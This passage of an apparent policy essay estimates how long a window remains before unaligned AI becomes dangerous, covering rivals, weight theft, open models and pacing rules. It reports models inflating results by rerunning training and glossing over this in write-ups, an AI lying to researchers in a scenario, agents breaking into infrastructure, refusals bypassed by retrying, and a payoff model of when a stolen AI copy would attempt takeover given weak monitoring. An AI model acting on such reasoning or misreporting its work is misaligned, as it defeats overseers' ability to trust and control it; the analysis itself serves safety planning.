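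METR took no payment for the work, though Anthropic supplied free use of its models. One member of the team had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work.

### OpenAI's pretraining loss

METR's other November analysis used data from OpenAI. A language model is first pretrained to predict text. Its pretraining loss measures how badly it predicts text it has not seen, so a lower loss is better. Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published the pretraining losses of the company's models in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) and proposed pretraining loss as a shared measure of AI progress.

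*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) fits two straight lines to the losses of 13 OpenAI models since GPT-3.5, all tested on a fixed sample of OpenAI's own code. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast.

Dividing D by seven would be a mistake because loss leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards for good results. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had about the same pretraining loss, but Lorica's *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (2026) gives their scores on a capability index as 127 and 149. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), also by Mowshowitz, points out that loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which were released almost three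 years apart. OpenAI's models improved a great deal in those years, mostly through the later stages of training.

So the measure missed much of the progress before 2026, and it may now exaggerate the acceleration. Two capability indices, including Epoch's, do not show the same break. According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), METR hypothesised on 5 December that the measures differ because some models gain more than others from writing more text as they work on a problem.

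There is also a fairly ordinary explanation for the break itself. In gw's Shortform (2026), the LessWrong user gw argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years, then solved the problem and applied two years of accumulated human research at once. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had described a model from around March 2026 as the result of two years of research. gw doesn't claim to know that this happened, but considers it the explanation that any alternative must improve on.

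A burst of delayed progress would leave fewer doublings before the closing point, but later doublings would take about as long as before. If the new pace lasts, D itself is smaller. The data are not yet sufficient to tell these cases apart, and some of the break may not be real. OpenAI acknowledges that its test sample is small, and the philosopher Toby Ord has suggested that the shape of the curve could be an artefact of measurement.

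Both cases shorten the time that remains.

### Epoch AI's test of independent research

Epoch AI tested whether models could do a whole piece of AI research without human help (Owen and Bye, 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*). It gave 3,000 GPU-hours each to Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, with no internet access, and asked them to invent a training technique that would beat a strong existing one. Epoch compared the results with Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, a technique in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. Human researchers had recently published it, and neither model had seen their paper.

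Neither model came close to matching the human technique. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 35% of its gain on a generous reading, apparently by copying older methods. But Sol's method made training much slower. After Epoch adjusted for that and excluded gains from outside the scope of the task, the figure was 15%. Fable 5's technique did not improve performance.

Both models also inflated their results by repeating nearly identical training runs, which can make a useless method score well by luck. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", then mentioned them only in passing in its write-up. GPT-5.6 Sol didn't mention its own reruns in its write-up.

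Two newer models had probably seen the paper describing the human technique in training, but neither matched the original. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score in the test by partly reconstructing the technique, while Claude Fable 5.1 tried to reconstruct it but gave up after several bad results. Owen and Bye conclude that both having ideas and carrying them out are bottlenecks.

This evidence points towards a longer window. As long as people have to choose the ideas and check the results, their speed limits how much a better model can accelerate research, which keeps r closer to 1. Misleading write-ups slow the checking. However, Epoch tested models on rediscovering only one technique, and it notes that recent models score far better than models from a year earlier would have.

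Epoch's result is compatible with METR's, because METR estimated how fast Anthropic's researchers and AI make progress together, while Epoch tested AI alone. A company can double its pace with models that would fail as independent researchers. But Epoch's test makes it less likely that the further jump in pace, which comes when AI no longer needs people to direct it, had already begun by October.

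### How past forecasts have fared

Forecasters have been wrong about the pace in both directions. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) compared the AI 2027 scenario with what happened in its first year. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo found that measurable progress was going at about 65% of the predicted pace, and in July they raised the figure to about 75% as more data came in. At 65%, the scenario's year-long takeoff would run from late 2027 to mid-2029.

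Meanwhile their forecasts were moving earlier. Between January and April 2026, Kokotajlo's median date for an Automated Coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. These shifts are about as long as the window in the 16-month example. But the AI Futures Project's medians for Top-Expert-Dominating AI also moved about 1.5 years earlier, so the expected time between the two milestones hardly changed. When forecasts for dangerous AI move earlier, the window may therefore stay the same length but open sooner, leaving less time to prepare for it.

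METR's assessment of Anthropic surprised many who follow the subject most closely. Mowshowitz writes that METR's own team had not expected substantial acceleration, and Greenblatt's highest figure for the year was at the bottom of the range that METR later considered unsurprising. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI was now speeding up progress by a factor of about 1.7, five months earlier than *AI 2027* had predicted. Although that scenario had overestimated overall progress in 2025, it had underestimated how soon AI would contribute to progress.

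All six forecasters now expect a Superhuman AI Researcher to arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. Before the assessment, Kokotajlo's forecast was the earliest in the group, and he gave a 50% chance of reaching that milestone before 2029. The forecasters published the update in a hurry and warned that the modelling might contain errors, though they thought it very unlikely that any would change the main conclusions.

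Other forecasts differ by years. In February, METR's *Notes* (2026) summarised a simpler, eight-parameter version of the AI Futures Model, in which AI automates 99% of AI research and development in about 2032. Mowshowitz's *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026) reports that by November the alignment researcher Paul Christiano thought AI might be able to take over within 6 to 12 months, while the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel expected superintelligence by 2030. The largest recent errors about AI's effect on research were underestimates, so a developer that plans for the 16-month window should also know what it would do if it had only five months.

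## Correcting the estimate for rivals, theft and open release

The estimates so far are for a single developer. With several developers, the window closes for everyone as soon as one of them takes an unaligned AI past the closing point, because a catastrophe that starts at one company will spread beyond it.

### What a lead is worth

Suppose the leading company would reach the closing point after 10 months at full speed, but stops just short of it. Its nearest rival is 6 months behind and does not stop, so the rival passes the closing point in month 16. Stopping therefore extends the window by 6 months, the length of the lead, and waiting past month 16 does not extend it further. If spies steal enough of the leader's work to cut the lead to 2 months, the window closes in month 12.

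The relevant lead is over the nearest developer that won't stop. If the second company also stops, the window lasts until the third catches up.

This calculation uses the same capability limit for everyone, but a careless rival's limit is lower than a careful leader's. If the rival's limit is 4 months of progress below the leader's, the window closes in month 12 even without theft. If it is 8 months below, the window closes in month 8, before the leader reaches its own limit. But the world may be better defended in month 16 than in month 10, particularly if the leader spends the time helping to defend it. The rival would then need a stronger AI to cause a catastrophe.

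### How far ahead the leaders are

A US company that stopped alone would probably gain little. In August 2026, SpaceX's Grok 4.6 scored about even with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and just behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on one widely watched index, according to Axios' *Musk and Zuck make AI comebacks* (2026). A fund manager told Axios that SpaceX and Meta had not really caught up, and a Meta employee said the company still felt behind. The index also leaves out the stronger models that leading companies have not released, which will probably reach the closing point first. Even so, the scores suggest that the upper end of Greenblatt's range, nine months for a company relying on its own lead, is optimistic.

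Researchers have more often measured the gaps between the US and China and between closed models and open-weight ones, which anyone can download and run. Epoch AI uses its index of general capability, and the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) uses its own overall measure. Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation* reports CAISI's result for a leading Chinese model. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) compared hacking skills in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, and Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* includes a later such comparison. Mowshowitz gives a personal judgement in *On Kimi K3*, which is about an open-weight model that the Chinese company Moonshot released in July.

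| Gap | Source | Period | Months behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| China behind the US, general | Epoch AI | since 2023 | 7 on average, from 4 to 14 |
| China behind the US, general | CAISI, in Digital Watch | April 2026 | about 8 |
| Kimi K3 behind closed models, general | Mowshowitz | July 2026 | at least 4, probably 6 |
| China behind the US, general | AI Futures Project | August 2026 | 4 to 8 |
| Open behind closed, general | Epoch AI | January to May 2026 | 4 on average |
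| Open behind closed, hacking | AISI | July 2026 | 4 to 7 |
| Open behind closed, hacking | Epoch AI | October 2026 | 6 to 7 |

Many of the best open-weight models are Chinese, so the two gaps overlap. The figures show no clear trend. AISI's July figure was below the 6 to 10 months it had measured through most of 2025, which suggested that open models were catching up on hacking. But AISI warned that open models might not match the jump that closed models had made in April, and Epoch's October figure is no smaller.

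Kimi K3 led some people to conclude that the gap had closed. Scaling01's *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* notes that Moonshot released it 37 days after Claude Fable 5 and 7 days after GPT-5.6 Sol. Its benchmark scores were close to those of both models. The Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S* quotes Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, who wrote that China had "caught up in frontier AI". Earlier in the year, *China has 'nearly erased' America's lead in AI* (Rogelberg, 2026) reported a Stanford finding that the best US model was only 2.7% ahead of the best Chinese one on Arena. People on Arena vote for the better of two answers, and a small difference in those votes can't be converted into a lead in months.

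Tests of dangerous skills showed a larger gap. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes 41 tasks in which models tried to turn a known software flaw into a working attack. Kimi K3 never ran code of its choice on the target, while the strongest models did so in an average of 20 tasks. In a simulated attack on a company network, Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps, against 28.5 for the best US models, though it finished the whole attack once in ten attempts. Chris McGuire, speaking at the Council on Foreign Relations, took the assessment to mean that Kimi K3 was about six months behind on hacking.

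That is at the low end of Amodei's estimate in May that China was 6 to 12 months behind in the most dangerous hacking skills, according to Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026). Benchmark scores probably understate how far behind followers are. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) observes that closed models tend to be more robust and more useful than open ones with similar scores.

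### Why China might need a year to catch up

In August, the AI Futures Project put the raw US lead at 4 to 8 months, but estimated that China would need about a year to catch up if the US halted. The raw lead is roughly how long ago US models were as good as China's are now. The catch-up time is how long Chinese developers would take to reach the current US level without new American models and discoveries to learn from. The two would be equal only if Chinese developers could make the same progress as quickly as US companies did.

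If every US company stopped after 10 months and China took another 12 months to catch up, the window would last 22 months. A US company that stopped alone would not get this extra time, because its American competitors would overtake it and Chinese developers could learn from them.

Faster progress in the US could also increase the time China needs to catch up. A six-month gap contains one and a half doublings of capability at four months per doubling, but three at two months per doubling, which METR's estimate for Anthropic would imply. A rival that still took four months per doubling would need a year to make up those three. Mowshowitz similarly writes of Kimi K3 that the gap was fewer months than before but "the months are denser now".

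A year is still far less than some plans require. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) argues that reducing the risk to a very low level would take many years of slowdown, and that the US lead is "nowhere near that long".

### Learning from a stronger model

Developers with fewer chips can save computing power through distillation, training a model on a stronger model's outputs. In *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), Epoch AI guesses from patchy evidence that distillation can reduce the computing power a developer needs severalfold. In 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing power as the Chinese companies MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined. If distillation cut the need by a factor of five, a tenfold disadvantage would become a twofold one.

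The savings are greatest for narrow skills. A model slightly smaller than DeepSeek-R1, trained on R1's outputs, scored 94% on a set of mathematics problems, against R1's 97%. A much smaller model scored 84% on that set, but only 29% on a harder mathematics contest where R1 scored 80%. Distillation also takes little data. Developers can distil R1 with about 4 billion tokens (the fragments of text that models process), and MiniMax may have collected 100 billion from Claude.

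Distillation alone is generally not enough to make a model reason well in many settings. The model also needs to practise tasks itself, which takes additional computing power and infrastructure. A leading company can also make distillation harder by refusing to sell access to its best models.

Rivals can copy ideas too. A small academic team nearly reproduced AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures, within seven months of its release. Several companies built reasoning models within months of OpenAI's first. But Epoch points out that a rival that knew on release day how to reproduce a new model would still have to train its own, which might take three months while the leader kept advancing.

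Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026) reviewed more than 300 Chinese documents, including papers, patents and company disclosures, and found Chinese organisations using increasingly sophisticated methods to train on American models' outputs, which could weaken US limits on chip sales to China. According to McGuire at the Council on Foreign Relations, the White House has also accused Moonshot of using banned US chips in Thailand and data taken illicitly from US companies to train Kimi K3.

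If the US can prevent much of this, its lead should grow. *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) reported in late November that Chinese models might fall up to nine months behind under export controls and a crackdown on distillation. Epoch expects the gap to stay about the same or widen over the next two or three years, partly because companies with more chips can run more AIs on their own research.

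### Stealing the model itself

A thief who takes a model's weights, the numbers that training produced, gets a finished model as capable as the original without having to train it, and can begin improving it straight away. The lead then shrinks to the time the thief needs to get the model running and make the next improvement, which is why the example above leaves 2 months and not zero. If the leader has already trained a model beyond the closing point, even without using it, theft of that model may leave no lead.

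The AI Futures Project judges that US companies are far from having security that could withstand a nation state. No published audit supports this judgement, but in July OpenAI's own agents broke into parts of its research infrastructure without a government's help. The group warns that if US companies race to superhuman AI with security this weak, China could have the same capabilities almost immediately. Slowing down while urgently improving security might therefore leave the US with a larger lead at the most dangerous level of capability.

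A company that stops at the closing point also has to protect its most valuable model while it waits. It may have to decide whether to stop when the evidence is uncertain. In the *AI 2027* scenario, the leading company's researchers discover that their AI has lied to them about research that could expose its misalignment. China is only a few months behind, and the people deciding whether to slow down would lose power if they did.

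### Copies nobody is watching

The original developer can't monitor a copy on someone else's computers or restrict what it can reach. AISI notes that a company can't withdraw a model's weights once it has released them, and that users can remove the safeguards. DeepSeek V4-Pro sometimes refused AISI's hacking tasks, but a few more attempts got past the refusals. Kimi K3's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting attacks in the joint British and American tests.

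An unwatched copy can do harm even if it is well behind the best closed models. Epoch reports that GLM-5.3, an open-weight model, turned published security fixes for six Firefox releases into working one-click attacks before users received the updates, at a cost of about $1,000 per release. Epoch also found in 2025 that models able to run on consumer hardware matched the best AI from a year or less earlier. At that pace, a dangerous model would be on a very large number of computers within about a year, unless developers stopped releasing weights.

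Safety that comes from incentives depends on someone keeping a bargain with the AI. The original developer can promise to treat its AI well, but it can't keep that promise to a copy in a thief's hands, and the thief may offer the copy nothing. In the earlier example, with payoffs of 10 for cooperating, 100 for a successful takeover and 0 for a failed one, the AI would rebel if its chance of success were above 10%. If cooperating with the thief is worth only 2, the copy rebels at any chance above 2%.

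Poor monitoring has a similar effect even if the reward stays at 10. If nobody would notice a failed attempt, failing might leave the copy almost as well off as before, with a payoff of 9 instead of 0. The threshold is then (10 − 9) / (100 − 9), or about 1%. Poor monitoring probably also raises the copy's chance of success.

Open models also help defenders. Hugging Face used the open-weight GLM-5.2 to help defend itself during the July attack, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that systems that stop one attack can stop millions more. Papadatos, a critic, replies that criminals can change tactics within a week, faster than a hospital can. AISI describes the lag of 4 to 7 months between closed and open models as a chance for defenders to prepare using the stronger models.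 That would be enough time to fix a good deal of software, though probably not for every hospital to install the fixes.

### Adding risk across companies

Small risks taken by several developers can add up to a large one. In its example of an 18-month takeoff, the AI Futures Project assumes a 75% risk of an irreversible AI takeover if development proceeds at full speed. It supposes that regulation could reduce this to about 40% while keeping the US ahead of China. Spread across three leading companies over the 18 months, a 40% risk would allow each company an average of about 1% a month.

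Three companies over 18 months make 54 company-months. The chance of getting through all of them without a takeover is 0.99^54, or about 58%, so the total risk is

1 − 0.99^54 ≈ 42%

A single company would run a risk of about 17% over the same period. For comparison, the group notes that the US aviation regulator allows at most a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight-hour.

The calculation assumes that the risk is the same for every company-month and independent of the others, and it covers only the three companies. In practice the risks are connected, because companies use similar methods and copy one another. Suppose there is a 50% chance that those methods work and the risk is zero, and a 50% chance that they work badly and the risk is 2% a month. The average monthly risk is still 1%, but the total risk is about 33%, because in half the cases nothing goes wrong.

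Differences in risk between companies matter more. If one company runs a 5% risk each month and the other two run 1% each, their combined risk over 18 months is about 72%. If the two careful companies halve their monthly risk, the combined risk falls only to about 67%.

Regulation that slows progress also gives companies more months in which to run risks. If takeoff lasted 30 months, each of the three companies could run a risk of only about 0.57% a month to keep the total at 40%. The AI Futures Project would allow more risk in some months than in others, because it expects the early part of takeoff to be less dangerous.

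### Whether competition makes developers careful

Competition also gives developers reasons for caution. A bank that buys AI to run its systems doesn't want a model that breaks into other people's computers, and if it has several suppliers, it can leave one that sells such a model. A monopolist would have less reason to worry about losing customers this way. A company that has to pay for the damage its AI causes also has a reason to prevent it, and a public failure can drive away customers and staff.

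Companies might even compete to be safer. The AI Futures Project suggests that if they all trusted the same outside risk assessments, each could lower its risk a little and wait for the others to do the same. It compares this to a repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which players can learn to cooperate over many rounds. But it calls the arrangement very fragile, because any leading company could go back to racing and the rest would probably follow.

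These pressures work best against harm that customers can see and courts can measure. Buyers can't see an AI's hidden aims, and a company may use its most dangerous models only for its own research, where it has no customers to lose. Courts can't make a company pay more than it owns, and they might not exist after a loss of control. Liability also doesn't deter a foreign intelligence service that has stolen the weights.

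Recent buying habits suggest customers care a lot about price. Mozilla's technology chief told Axios that cheaper models were good enough for many routine tasks and could cost up to 50 times less. That gives developers a reason to save money on monitoring if buyers can't tell how well each company monitors its models. Customers or insurers could reward the safer company only if someone estimated each company's risk, and METR's *Frontier Risk Report* gave no numerical estimates.

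## Lengthening the window by slowing AI development

Pacing means deliberately slowing the advance of AI capabilities, without necessarily stopping it. A company that stops alone gains only as much time as its lead over its nearest rival, so most pacing proposals would slow every American company at once and use the longer US lead over China. In *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, Leicht (2026) compares pacing to flattening a curve but complains that nobody knows how it would work, which lets supporters promise benefits that no actual mechanism would deliver.

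### Waiting periods

A waiting period would require a company that has trained a stronger model to keep using older models to build the next one until the wait ends. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes a wait of 60 to 90 days, which a government agency could extend, for any model with significantly greater capabilities. The aim is to prevent AIs from building their own successors without human involvement or understanding. In August, the AI Futures Project suggested a much stricter rule, under which companies could use only models that had finished training at least nine months earlier.

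Delaying a model's use in research gives staff time to test it before it can sabotage their work or train its successor to share its aims. If the company can sell the model in the meantime, the public also sees what the model can do before it speeds up research.

Lifland used the AI Futures Project's simulation to estimate the delay. A wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the full automation of AI research by about 2 months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by 3.5 to 5 months. A 14-day wait, maintained throughout takeoff, would delay the first by about 2 weeks and the second by about 4. These are medians of wide ranges. For the longer wait, Lifland made the generous assumption that it starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model, while Amodei's would cover only significant ones.

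Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, ran the simulation through to superintelligence. A 14-day wait delayed superintelligence by 37 days, and a 60-day wait delayed it by 126 days. They point out that neither would provide the "extra year or two" that Amodei wrote in September of gaining.

The effect is small because research continues with a model that is only slightly weaker. It still exceeds the wait itself in the long run, because every generation of models comes from research done by weaker AI. A simple calculation shows how this adds up. Suppose capability doubles every two months, each doubling also doubles the research labour that AI supplies, and the pace of research grows with labour to the power of 0.55. That exponent comes from a model by Greenblatt, which Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*,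 also uses. If D is the doubling time without a wait, W the length of the wait and D′ the new doubling time, then

D′ = D × 2^(0.55 × W / D′)

Here W / D′ is the number of doublings by which the models doing the research lag behind the newest one. For a window of four doublings, the results are:

| Wait | Each doubling (months) | Four doublings (months) | Time gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.0 | 8.0 | none |
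| 14 days | 2.2 | 8.7 | 3 weeks |
| 60 days | 2.7 | 10.7 | 2.7 months |
| 90 days | 2.9 | 11.8 | 3.8 months |
| 9 months | 4.4 | 17.5 | 9.5 months |

This leaves out the first months after a rule takes effect, but the results for the shorter waits are close to Lifland's figures. Only the nine-month rule more than doubles the window. A wait also matters more when progress is fast, because a model of the same age is then further behind. A 60-day wait lengthens this window by a third, but would lengthen it by less than a fifth if doublings took four months.

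To enforce a wait, auditors have to examine what a new model is doing and decide whether it counts as AI research. Exceptions for testing and safety research would be useful, but a company could mislabel forbidden work to fit them. It could also run the new model on computers the auditors don't know about. For that reason, Lifland (2026) argues in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* that nearly every restriction on AI research requires verified records of how companies use their computing power, even if the restriction doesn't mention computing power. If the wait applies only inside the company, outside customers could still use the new model for their own AI research.

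### Caps on computing power for AI research

Regulators could instead limit the share of its computing power that a company uses to improve capabilities. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, give an example in which a company uses 64% of its computing power this way and 19% to serve customers. They estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay the intelligence explosion (the rapid progress that automated research could bring) by roughly a year. They don't expect that year to be enough to prevent an AI takeover, and would use it to set up something more durable.

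Going from 64% to 15% would leave researchers with less than a quarter of their computing power. In Greenblatt's model, the pace of research also grows with computing power raised to the power of 0.45. If labour stayed the same, the pace would fall to about 52% of its earlier level. If AI supplied all the labour and had to run on the same capped chips, it would fall to about 23%.

But the amount allowed under a 15% cap grows with the total. According to *AI Takeoff* (ronbodkin, 2026), the AI Futures Project's simulation assumes that computing power grows by about 180% a year. At that rate, researchers under the cap would regain their original computing power in about 17 months.

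Tadepalli's argument, if correct, strengthens the case for a cap. METR attributed about 80% of the speed-up at Anthropic to AI. Tadepalli replies that when researchers become more productive, their company has good reason to buy more chips to test their ideas, and that some of the speed-up would then come from the chips. Counted this way, AI's share falls below half.

Larsen and Dean would have each company log every job on its chips, with details such as who ran it, for how long and on what data. People and AI classifiers would sort the jobs. Any work that improves capabilities would count towards the cap, even if it also helps safety. The company would publish the totals, perhaps every two weeks, along with descriptions of about 30 randomly chosen projects that it had not classified as capabilities work. An outside auditor would check the records.

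A company could evade the cap by using computing power outside its records or by mislabelling research. Staff under pressure can do either without an outright lie, by gradually stretching a definition. In a longer version of the proposal, Dean and Larsen (2026) estimate that robust auditing could keep the error to about 6% even when companies try to cheat. If that means 6% of all computing power, a company capped at 15% could be using 21%, two-fifths more than the rule allows.

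Ending a cap can undo some of the delay. AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* explains that a restriction leads to unusually fast progress later if it ends suddenly and developers can catch up to where they would have been without it. A company that went from 15% back to 64% overnight would have more than four times as much computing power for research. By then its models would also be more capable than when the cap began.

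### Minimum shares for customers and safety

The AI Futures Project's August proposal would limit capabilities research indirectly. Each company would have to devote at least 70% of its computing power to outside customers and at least 25% to safety research, leaving at most 5% for everything else, including capabilities research. Companies could keep earning money from their existing models.

A regulator would struggle to tell safety research from capabilities research, because many projects mix the two and the company understands them better than the regulator does. So companies would have to publish the results of all work done with the safety share, and nearly all the code. A company that used the share to improve capabilities would then have to reveal the results to its competitors. But researchers might avoid experimenting on their company's best systems for fear of revealing how those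 systems work, which would make the research less relevant. The group would therefore start with a safety share of about 5%, low enough that little would be lost if companies spent all of it on capabilities, and raise the share as the rules improved.

The customer share also has a loophole, because an outside firm could pay to use a model, generate training data with it and sell the data back to the developer. To prevent this, companies would agree not to buy AI-generated data or train on their customers' data, and auditors and whistleblowers would watch for violations. Even a 100% customer share, which would amount to a pause on training, would not stop people from finding ways to run existing models more cheaply.

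In its modelling, the group assumed that the safety share would advance capabilities as much as another 5% of computing power used for them directly. The total is then the equivalent of 10%, less than Larsen and Dean's cap allows, so the two minimums should gain at least as much time as the cap if they start on the same date.

A company could also expand safety research by taking computing power only from customers. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, modelled a company that does this and leaves capabilities research untouched. Capabilities arrive on the same dates, but the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14% if the danger is lower to begin with. Also cutting capabilities research improved the result by at most one percentage point under any rule Gan tested. This suggests that what companies do during the window can matter more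 than its length. But the result depends on computing power reliably producing safety knowledge, and more chips will help less if researchers lack good ideas or ways to check their results.

### Delayed training runs

A company can also put off training its next model. Anthropic has delayed pretraining by at least six weeks, from November to January. Lifland estimates that this postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days.

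The effect is so small because research continues during the delay. Anthropic's researchers can spend the six weeks improving their methods with the models they already have, and can use the idle chips for experiments. Pretraining that starts in January will use better methods than it would have in November, and should produce a better model. A delay that also stopped research would slow AI development much more.

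Lifland thinks the simulation slightly underestimates the delay. One possible reason is that large models arrive in steps, and researchers can't use the next one until it is ready. The estimate of 2 to 3 days also excludes what Anthropic achieves during the six weeks. The company says it mainly wants to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights. If better security prevents a theft that would have shortened the US lead by months, the six weeks will have done far more good than a delay of 2 to 3 days would alone.

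### Limits based on assessed risk

Caps and waiting periods slow both safe and dangerous work. A government could instead let companies proceed as fast as they like as long as the risk stays below a set limit. Amodei wants the government to be able to block the training or internal use of a model that poses an unacceptable risk. The Institute for Progress (IFP) proposes setting thresholds for automated AI research in advance. A company that crossed one would have incentives to move resources into spreading existing AI or into safety work.

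In the AI Futures Project's version, several outside organisations with the same access as employees would estimate how much risk each company was about to take. The regulator would average their estimates, using the same weights for every company. Companies would gain from precautions that a cap doesn't reward. For example, if staff caught a model trying to make its successor loyal to itself, the company could lower its risk rating by withdrawing the model. Under a cap, it could keep using the model as long as it stayed within its allowance.

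The obvious way for a company to evade such a limit is to persuade the assessors that the risk is low. The company supplies much of the evidence, and no meter reading can prove an assessor wrong. A government could also use risk ratings to punish a company it disliked, which is harder with a cap that applies equally to everyone. Nobody can say how much time this kind of limit would add, since cautious assessors might stop development for years and optimistic ones might never slow it. In August the AI Futures Project considered this kind of limit the best system if done well. By December, Lifland was recommending caps on computing power over Amodei's approach of blocking models whose safety had not kept up with their capabilities.

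### What the developers have promised

Amodei announced Anthropic's training delay on 30 November, along with several other steps. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that the company will try a 14-day waiting period for each model that "advances the frontier", and will extend the training delay if necessary. Amodei said that no security incident had prompted the delay. Anthropic has also begun working with outside evaluators who have roughly the same access as employees. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, reports that the company has also paused the general release of new frontier models. The release pause reduces misuse by customers but doesn't slow research inside the company.

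Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" in a race where leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. This is compatible with Lifland's estimate, because Anthropic can give up much of its lead while barely changing when dangerous AI arrives. Readers of StanislavKrym (2026), *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, disagreed about how much Anthropic gave up by delaying. One asked whether it had finished pretraining some models and would have spent those weeks on later stages of training anyway. Another thought a sham delay would be so egregious that someone inside the company would expose it.

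Other developers have mostly voiced agreement. When Amodei first called for a slowdown in September, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind agreed within hours, according to *Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee* (Trent, 2026). Trent suspects that Anthropic's warnings are partly marketing and that slowing the frontier would protect its position. Over 1,000 employees of leading AI companies have signed an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of pacing AI development. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists OpenAI as also wanting to pace development, but calls even Anthropic's standards "woefully inadequate".

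Whether one company's restraint encourages others depends on what they stand to gain by racing. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* (Carlsmith, 2026), written by an Anthropic employee in a personal capacity, gives an example with two rival countries. The chance of extinction is 50% if your country builds superintelligence first, 60% if the other does, and 10% if neither rushes. If your rival is rushing, you have reason to rush too, because the risk is lower if you win. But if your rival is holding back, rushing raises the risk from 10% to 50%, and winning may not be worth that. Each side's best choice depends on what it expects of the other, so a believable show of restraint can change the outcome, though it won't sway a rival who thinks the danger is imaginary.

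Companies could promise to pause if others do, but Irving (2026) doubts in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* that this is easier than pausing unilaterally. A company would have to judge from ambiguous evidence whether its rivals had met the condition, and companies rarely act on such evidence. Irving would rather see one company pause on its own terms, move its staff to alignment and products, and resume training if nobody follows.

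### When to spend a limited amount of delay

If the US can delay AI development by only about a year, Carlsmith's argument for the sweet spot supports saving that year until AI can help most with safety. *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?* adds that researchers can then experiment on systems close to the ones they are worried about.

Suppose AI makes safety research twice as fast now and will make it ten times as fast later. A 12-month delay now is worth 24 months of unaided research, and the same delay later is worth 120. Even if the later delay had only a one-in-four chance of happening, it would be worth 30 months on average. Waiting to use the delay is better on average as long as that chance is above 20%.

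The answer changes for work that AI speeds up less, such as the hardest conceptual research. If AI makes that research 1.2 times as fast now and twice as fast later, waiting is better only if the chance of actually stopping is above 60%. Some of the research may also need calendar time, because people can take years to abandon a bad theory and find a better one. But they often abandon it only when new evidence comes in, and experiments on more advanced AI would provide more evidence.

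People who plan to slow AI development later may not do it. The AI Futures Project warns that a government planning to act once AI has automated coding might change its mind, or might not agree that this has happened until AI has reached a more dangerous milestone. Starting early sets a precedent and gives auditors and companies practice while mistakes still do fairly little harm. Lifland counts practice among the benefits of Anthropic's 14-day wait. Carlsmith also wants people to develop the means to slow down before they know whether they will need them.

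The choice of measure also affects when the delay comes. A fixed-percentage cap on AI R&D compute adds most of its delay early, while AI capabilities are relatively low. Waiting periods slow progress less at first and more as AI takes over the research. In *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, elifland and romeo (2026) slightly prefer caps but would ideally combine the two to get an immediate and lasting slowdown.

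In August, members of the AI Futures Project disagreed about whether to slow down aggressively straight away, though all wanted to start with a moderate trial. By December, the group was recommending a pause on AI research and development as soon as possible, while the US tried to negotiate an international slowdown. According to ronbodkin, the group's median forecast for Top-Expert-Dominating AI is July 2027, so a delay starting in January would already be late if that forecast is right.

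ronbodkin's own version of the simulation gives February 2029. It assumes that AI will be much slower to learn which experimental gains lead to models that are really better, because that is hard to measure. A year of delay spent in 2027 would then run out before AI could give researchers the most help. A waiting period that starts short, and that an agency can lengthen as evidence comes in, depends less on knowing which forecast is right.

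## How much alignment work has to be finished, and how to divide the time

How much delay people need depends on how much work they must finish while unaligned AI can still be used safely. Some planners want to solve alignment completely in that time. Others want to prepare an AI that can solve it for them, or to learn enough to justify stopping.

### Three finish lines

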